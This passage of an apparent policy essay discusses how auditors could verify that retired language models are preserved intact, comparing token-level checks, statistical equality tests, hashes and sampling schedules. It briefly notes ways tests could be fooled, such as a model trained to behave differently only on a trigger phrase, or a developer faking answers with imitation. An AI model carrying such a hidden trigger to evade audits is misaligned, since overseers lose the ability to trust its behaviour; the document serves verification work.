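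The collector should keep most of the prompts secret but publish a salted hash of the whole collection on the day it is made, to prove later that nobody has changed the prompts. The auditor could then reveal a few prompts in each test and not use them again.

### Checking a saved reply token by token

Asking a restored model to write an old reply again is a poor test, because one changed token alters everything after it. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, instead feed the model the old prompt and reply and check which token it would have chosen at each position. An early disagreement doesn't affect the later comparisons, because the model always continues from the saved text.

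The method also works for replies that involved chance, as long as someone saved the random seed. Many servers choose a token by giving each candidate i a total,

total_i = s_i + T × g_i

where s_i is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature and g_i is a random number generated from the seed. The server picks the token with the highest total. An auditor with the seed can generate the same random numbers, so the only thing that can differ is the scores. The auditor then subtracts the saved token's total from the highest total. The gap is zero if the restored model makes the same choice, small if two tokens were nearly tied, and large if something is wrong.

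In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, about the length of a long paragraph, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model rounded to 4 bits from the original. The method was less sensitive when they allowed for two different generations of chip. For one model, it could then hardly detect a small change in temperature, although it still clearly detected large faults.

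A model restored years later will probably run on chips that didn't exist when people used it, so the auditor has to know how much its replies can be expected to differ because of hardware alone. The developer can help by recording the model's replies to the same prompts on several kinds of chip while the model is in service.

Karvonen and colleagues are less optimistic than *TOPLOC* about that paper's fingerprints of a model's internal activations. They found that its single threshold misses small deviations such as rounding. Their own version detected 4-bit rounding from two tokens. Such fingerprints show that a model could have processed a text, but not that it wrote it.

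### Comparing many replies statistically

For many retired models, only the text of old conversations has survived, without seeds or probabilities. An auditor can then ask whether the old and new replies look like samples from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out an early version of this test:

1. Collect several old and several new replies to each of the same prompts.
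2. Measure how similar two replies are by counting the positions where they have the same token.
3. Calculate the average similarity between two old replies (A), between two new ones (B), and between an old and a new one (C).
4. Compute D = A + B − 2C. If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to zero.
5. Shuffle the old and new replies together, divide them at random and compute D again. Repeat this many times. If the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, conclude that the models differ.

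With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, while wrongly rejecting an unchanged model 5% of the time. The alterations included rounding the weights and adding a hidden statistical watermark to the text. The test also usually detected fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 examples, but it rarely detected a reduction in the weights from 32 bits to 16. When Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 gave replies that didn't fit the weights Meta had published.

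Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use multiple-choice questions, such as asking a model to pick a number at random. Models pick some numbers more often than others, and the pattern differs from one model to another. The researchers collect 1,000 answers to each of five questions as a reference, then 50 new answers to each question for every audit. A standard statistical test compares the old and new answer frequencies for each question, and a formula combines the five results. For the four models they studied most closely, the method gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and collecting the reference answers cost less than a dollar.

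Anyone with an ordinary account could therefore collect a basic set of reference outputs for a model before it retires, without the developer's help. However, Miao and colleagues designed their test to catch companies that secretly serve a completely different model, which is easier than detecting a slightly altered one. The test also raises false alarms when the settings change. Instructions such as answering in lowercase made DeepSeek's Flash model fail at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was steadier, but minor changes still made it fail up to 31% of the time. An auditor testing a restored model would have to reproduce the original settings exactly.

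Chauvin and colleagues look for much smaller changes, using prompts for which the two most likely first tokens of the answer are almost exactly tied. A slight alteration to the weights can break the tie, so a model that used to alternate between two answers starts giving only one. To find such prompts, they try random ones three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. In tests on nine small open models, three answers to each of five prompts were enough to detect many alterations, including some made by a single step of extra training.

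This sensitivity is more useful for checking a model that is still running than one restored after ten years. The ties exist partly because of rounding, so new chips could break them even if every weight is intact. When two companies served the same model, the tied prompts overlapped only loosely.

| Method | Saved beforehand | Collected in each test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 replies | 250 replies | Detects a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, with 5% false alarms |
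| Karvonen and colleagues | Replies with their seeds | One pass through 300 saved tokens | Ranks a 4-bit version as more suspicious than the original over 99.9% of the time |
| Chauvin and colleagues | 250 one-token answers | 15 one-token answers | Ranks an altered model as more suspicious than the original about 90% of the time |
| Miao and colleagues | 5,000 short answers | 250 short answers | Right more than 99.5% of the time for four models, when the substitute is a different model |

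An auditor who runs many tests has to allow for false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 15 tests of intact models have a 54% chance of producing at least one. A second test with new samples would usually show whether an alarm was false, and the auditor could also require stronger evidence before declaring a failure.

### What a matching reply can't rule out

Behavioural tests would miss many changes that a hash would catch, because any change to the weights alters the hash completely. If someone trained a model to respond differently only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, the altered model would pass every test that didn't include that phrase. A few damaged weights might affect only answers about a narrow subject, such as medieval Hungary.

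A developer that had lost a model but kept millions of its conversations could also pass the test by training another model on them to imitate the original. This technique is called distillation, and Anthropic already has defences against other developers who use it to copy Claude's abilities. A long and varied test could probably distinguish the imitation from the original, but nobody knows how long the test would need to be.

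A developer could pass some tests without a model that imitates the old one. If the developer knew the five questions Miao and colleagues ask, a short program could pass by choosing answers at random with the recorded frequencies. Miao and colleagues state that their audit assesses how a service behaves and doesn't verify the weights.

Checking the hash and the behaviour together is much more informative than either check alone:

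| Hash | Replies | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | Match | The model is intact and works. |
| Matches | Differ | The listed files are intact, but the software, chips or settings are different or faulty. |
| Differs | Match | Someone converted the file to another format or changed it slightly, or it is an imitation. |
| Differs | Differ | The file is badly damaged or contains the wrong model. |

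The auditor can draw these conclusions only if the replies came from the hashed file, so the test must run on an isolated machine or secure hardware.

If a model was retired before anyone published its hash, the auditor could publish a hash of the file that produced the replies in a convincing restoration test. The evidence linking that file to the original model would never be stronger than the comparison made in that test.

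### Models that have come back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then reversed the decision within 24 hours after users protested, according to Sources' *OpenAI's 4o Valentine's breakup*. The reversal shows very little about preservation, because developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API and the company only had to make it selectable in ChatGPT again.

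Claude Opus 3 has stayed available to paying subscribers since its retirement, and Anthropic says it intends to approve requests for API access liberally. This is better evidence than any one-day test, because thousands of people can see that the model works and researchers can compare it with their old records. But it is evidence about only one running copy of one model. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for its other retired models, and running Opus 3 does not show whether their files are readable.

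The interruption of June 2026 was longer. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for all customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

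The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fable 5 was back the next day, which suggests that its weights had stayed on the company's servers or very close to them. But Fable 5 was among Anthropic's most valuable products, and the company hoped to sell it again as soon as possible, so it had a far stronger reason to keep those weights ready than it has for a model from 2023.

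Fable 5 came back with a new safety filter. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that when the filter blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. An auditor who compared replies from before and after the interruption might therefore have found differences even if the weights were identical. In a restoration test, the auditor should question the model without any filters the developer added later.

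None of these models had been restored from an archive, and no developer appears to have publicly restored a closed model from long-term storage. Anthropic could provide the first example by loading one of its oldest Claude models, which it withdrew before making its promise in November 2025.

### How many models to test

Restoration tests take too much work to run on every model every year, so an auditor would test a sample. Suppose a developer has 20 retired models, of which two no longer work, and the auditor picks three at random each year. The chance that all three work is

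18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 ≈ 0.716

so the auditor has a 28% chance of finding a broken model in the first year. Over five years, with a fresh random choice from all 20 each time, the chance is 1 − 0.716^5, or 81%.

If the auditor tests every model once before repeating any, the chance over five years rises to 95%. The table assumes that the models were already broken at the start and that a test always detects a broken model.

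| Broken models out of 20 | Found within one year | Within five years, with repeats | Within five years, without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 56% | 75% |
| 2 | 28% | 81% | 95% |
| 5 | 60% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 89% | Over 99.9% | 100% |

Avoiding repeats is better for finding accidents, but the developer then knows that a model it has just restored won't be tested again for several years, so it could delete that model without being caught in that time. One compromise is to test three models each year, picking two from those still waiting for a test and one from all 20.

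Losing even one model matters, and if models can be selected for testing more than once, the auditor would still have a 44% chance of missing the loss after five years. Cheap monthly storage proofs can cover all 20 models and would reveal most deletions much sooner. The auditor can then use restoration tests mainly to find lost keys, missing files and outdated code. These problems often affect many models at once because developers tend to reuse software and procedures. If ten models depended on one library that no longer worked, the auditor would have an 89% chance of finding the problem in the first year.

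### Costs, and the idea of regular restarts

Engineers' time costs more than chips in a restoration test. Renting 16 GPUs for three days at $3 an hour each would cost about $3,500, while two engineers spending two weeks getting the model to run, at $10,000 a week each, would cost $40,000. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that one test could cost several times as much as storing the model for thirty years. Three tests a year for thirty years would cost about $3.9 million, or roughly $200,000 for each of the 20 models, which is 0.2% of a $100 million training cost.

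When Anthropic announced its commitment in 2025, one commenter suggested restarting old models from time to time, because this would do more to satisfy any wish they have to continue. Another expected this to cost nearly as much as running the models permanently, with few of the benefits. The first replied that most of the cost of a service comes from computing for millions of users, so running a model once a month should cost very little unless the old software was hard to install.

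Installing the old software is probably the difficult part. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that engineers can't leave working software alone, because changes elsewhere break it. Packaging the model with its entire operating system would help, but companies replace their GPUs every few years, and old packages often fail or run very slowly on the new ones.

Running an old model for a test is much less demanding than offering it as a public service. The model can be slow, and a machine with no network connection can do without most security updates. A developer could keep a version of the code that runs on ordinary processors, which change less than GPUs do. If such a machine reads 200 gigabytes a second from its memory, a two-terabyte model would produce a token about every ten seconds. A 300-token reply would then take about 50 minutes, which is too slow for customers but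 fast enough for an auditor.

Running each model every few years also keeps repairs manageable, because the developer has to fix only what has broken since the last run, while staff still remember how the system works. After twenty years without a test, it might face dozens of faults at once, with nobody left to explain the code.

If a developer opened each restored model to the public for a day, former users could talk to it, researchers could repeat old experiments, and anyone who had saved old replies could compare them with new ones. The public would then no longer have to rely entirely on an auditor's report. But the developer would need enough chips to meet demand and would probably have to add safety filters, so public access would cost more than a private test and the results would be slightly harder to interpret.
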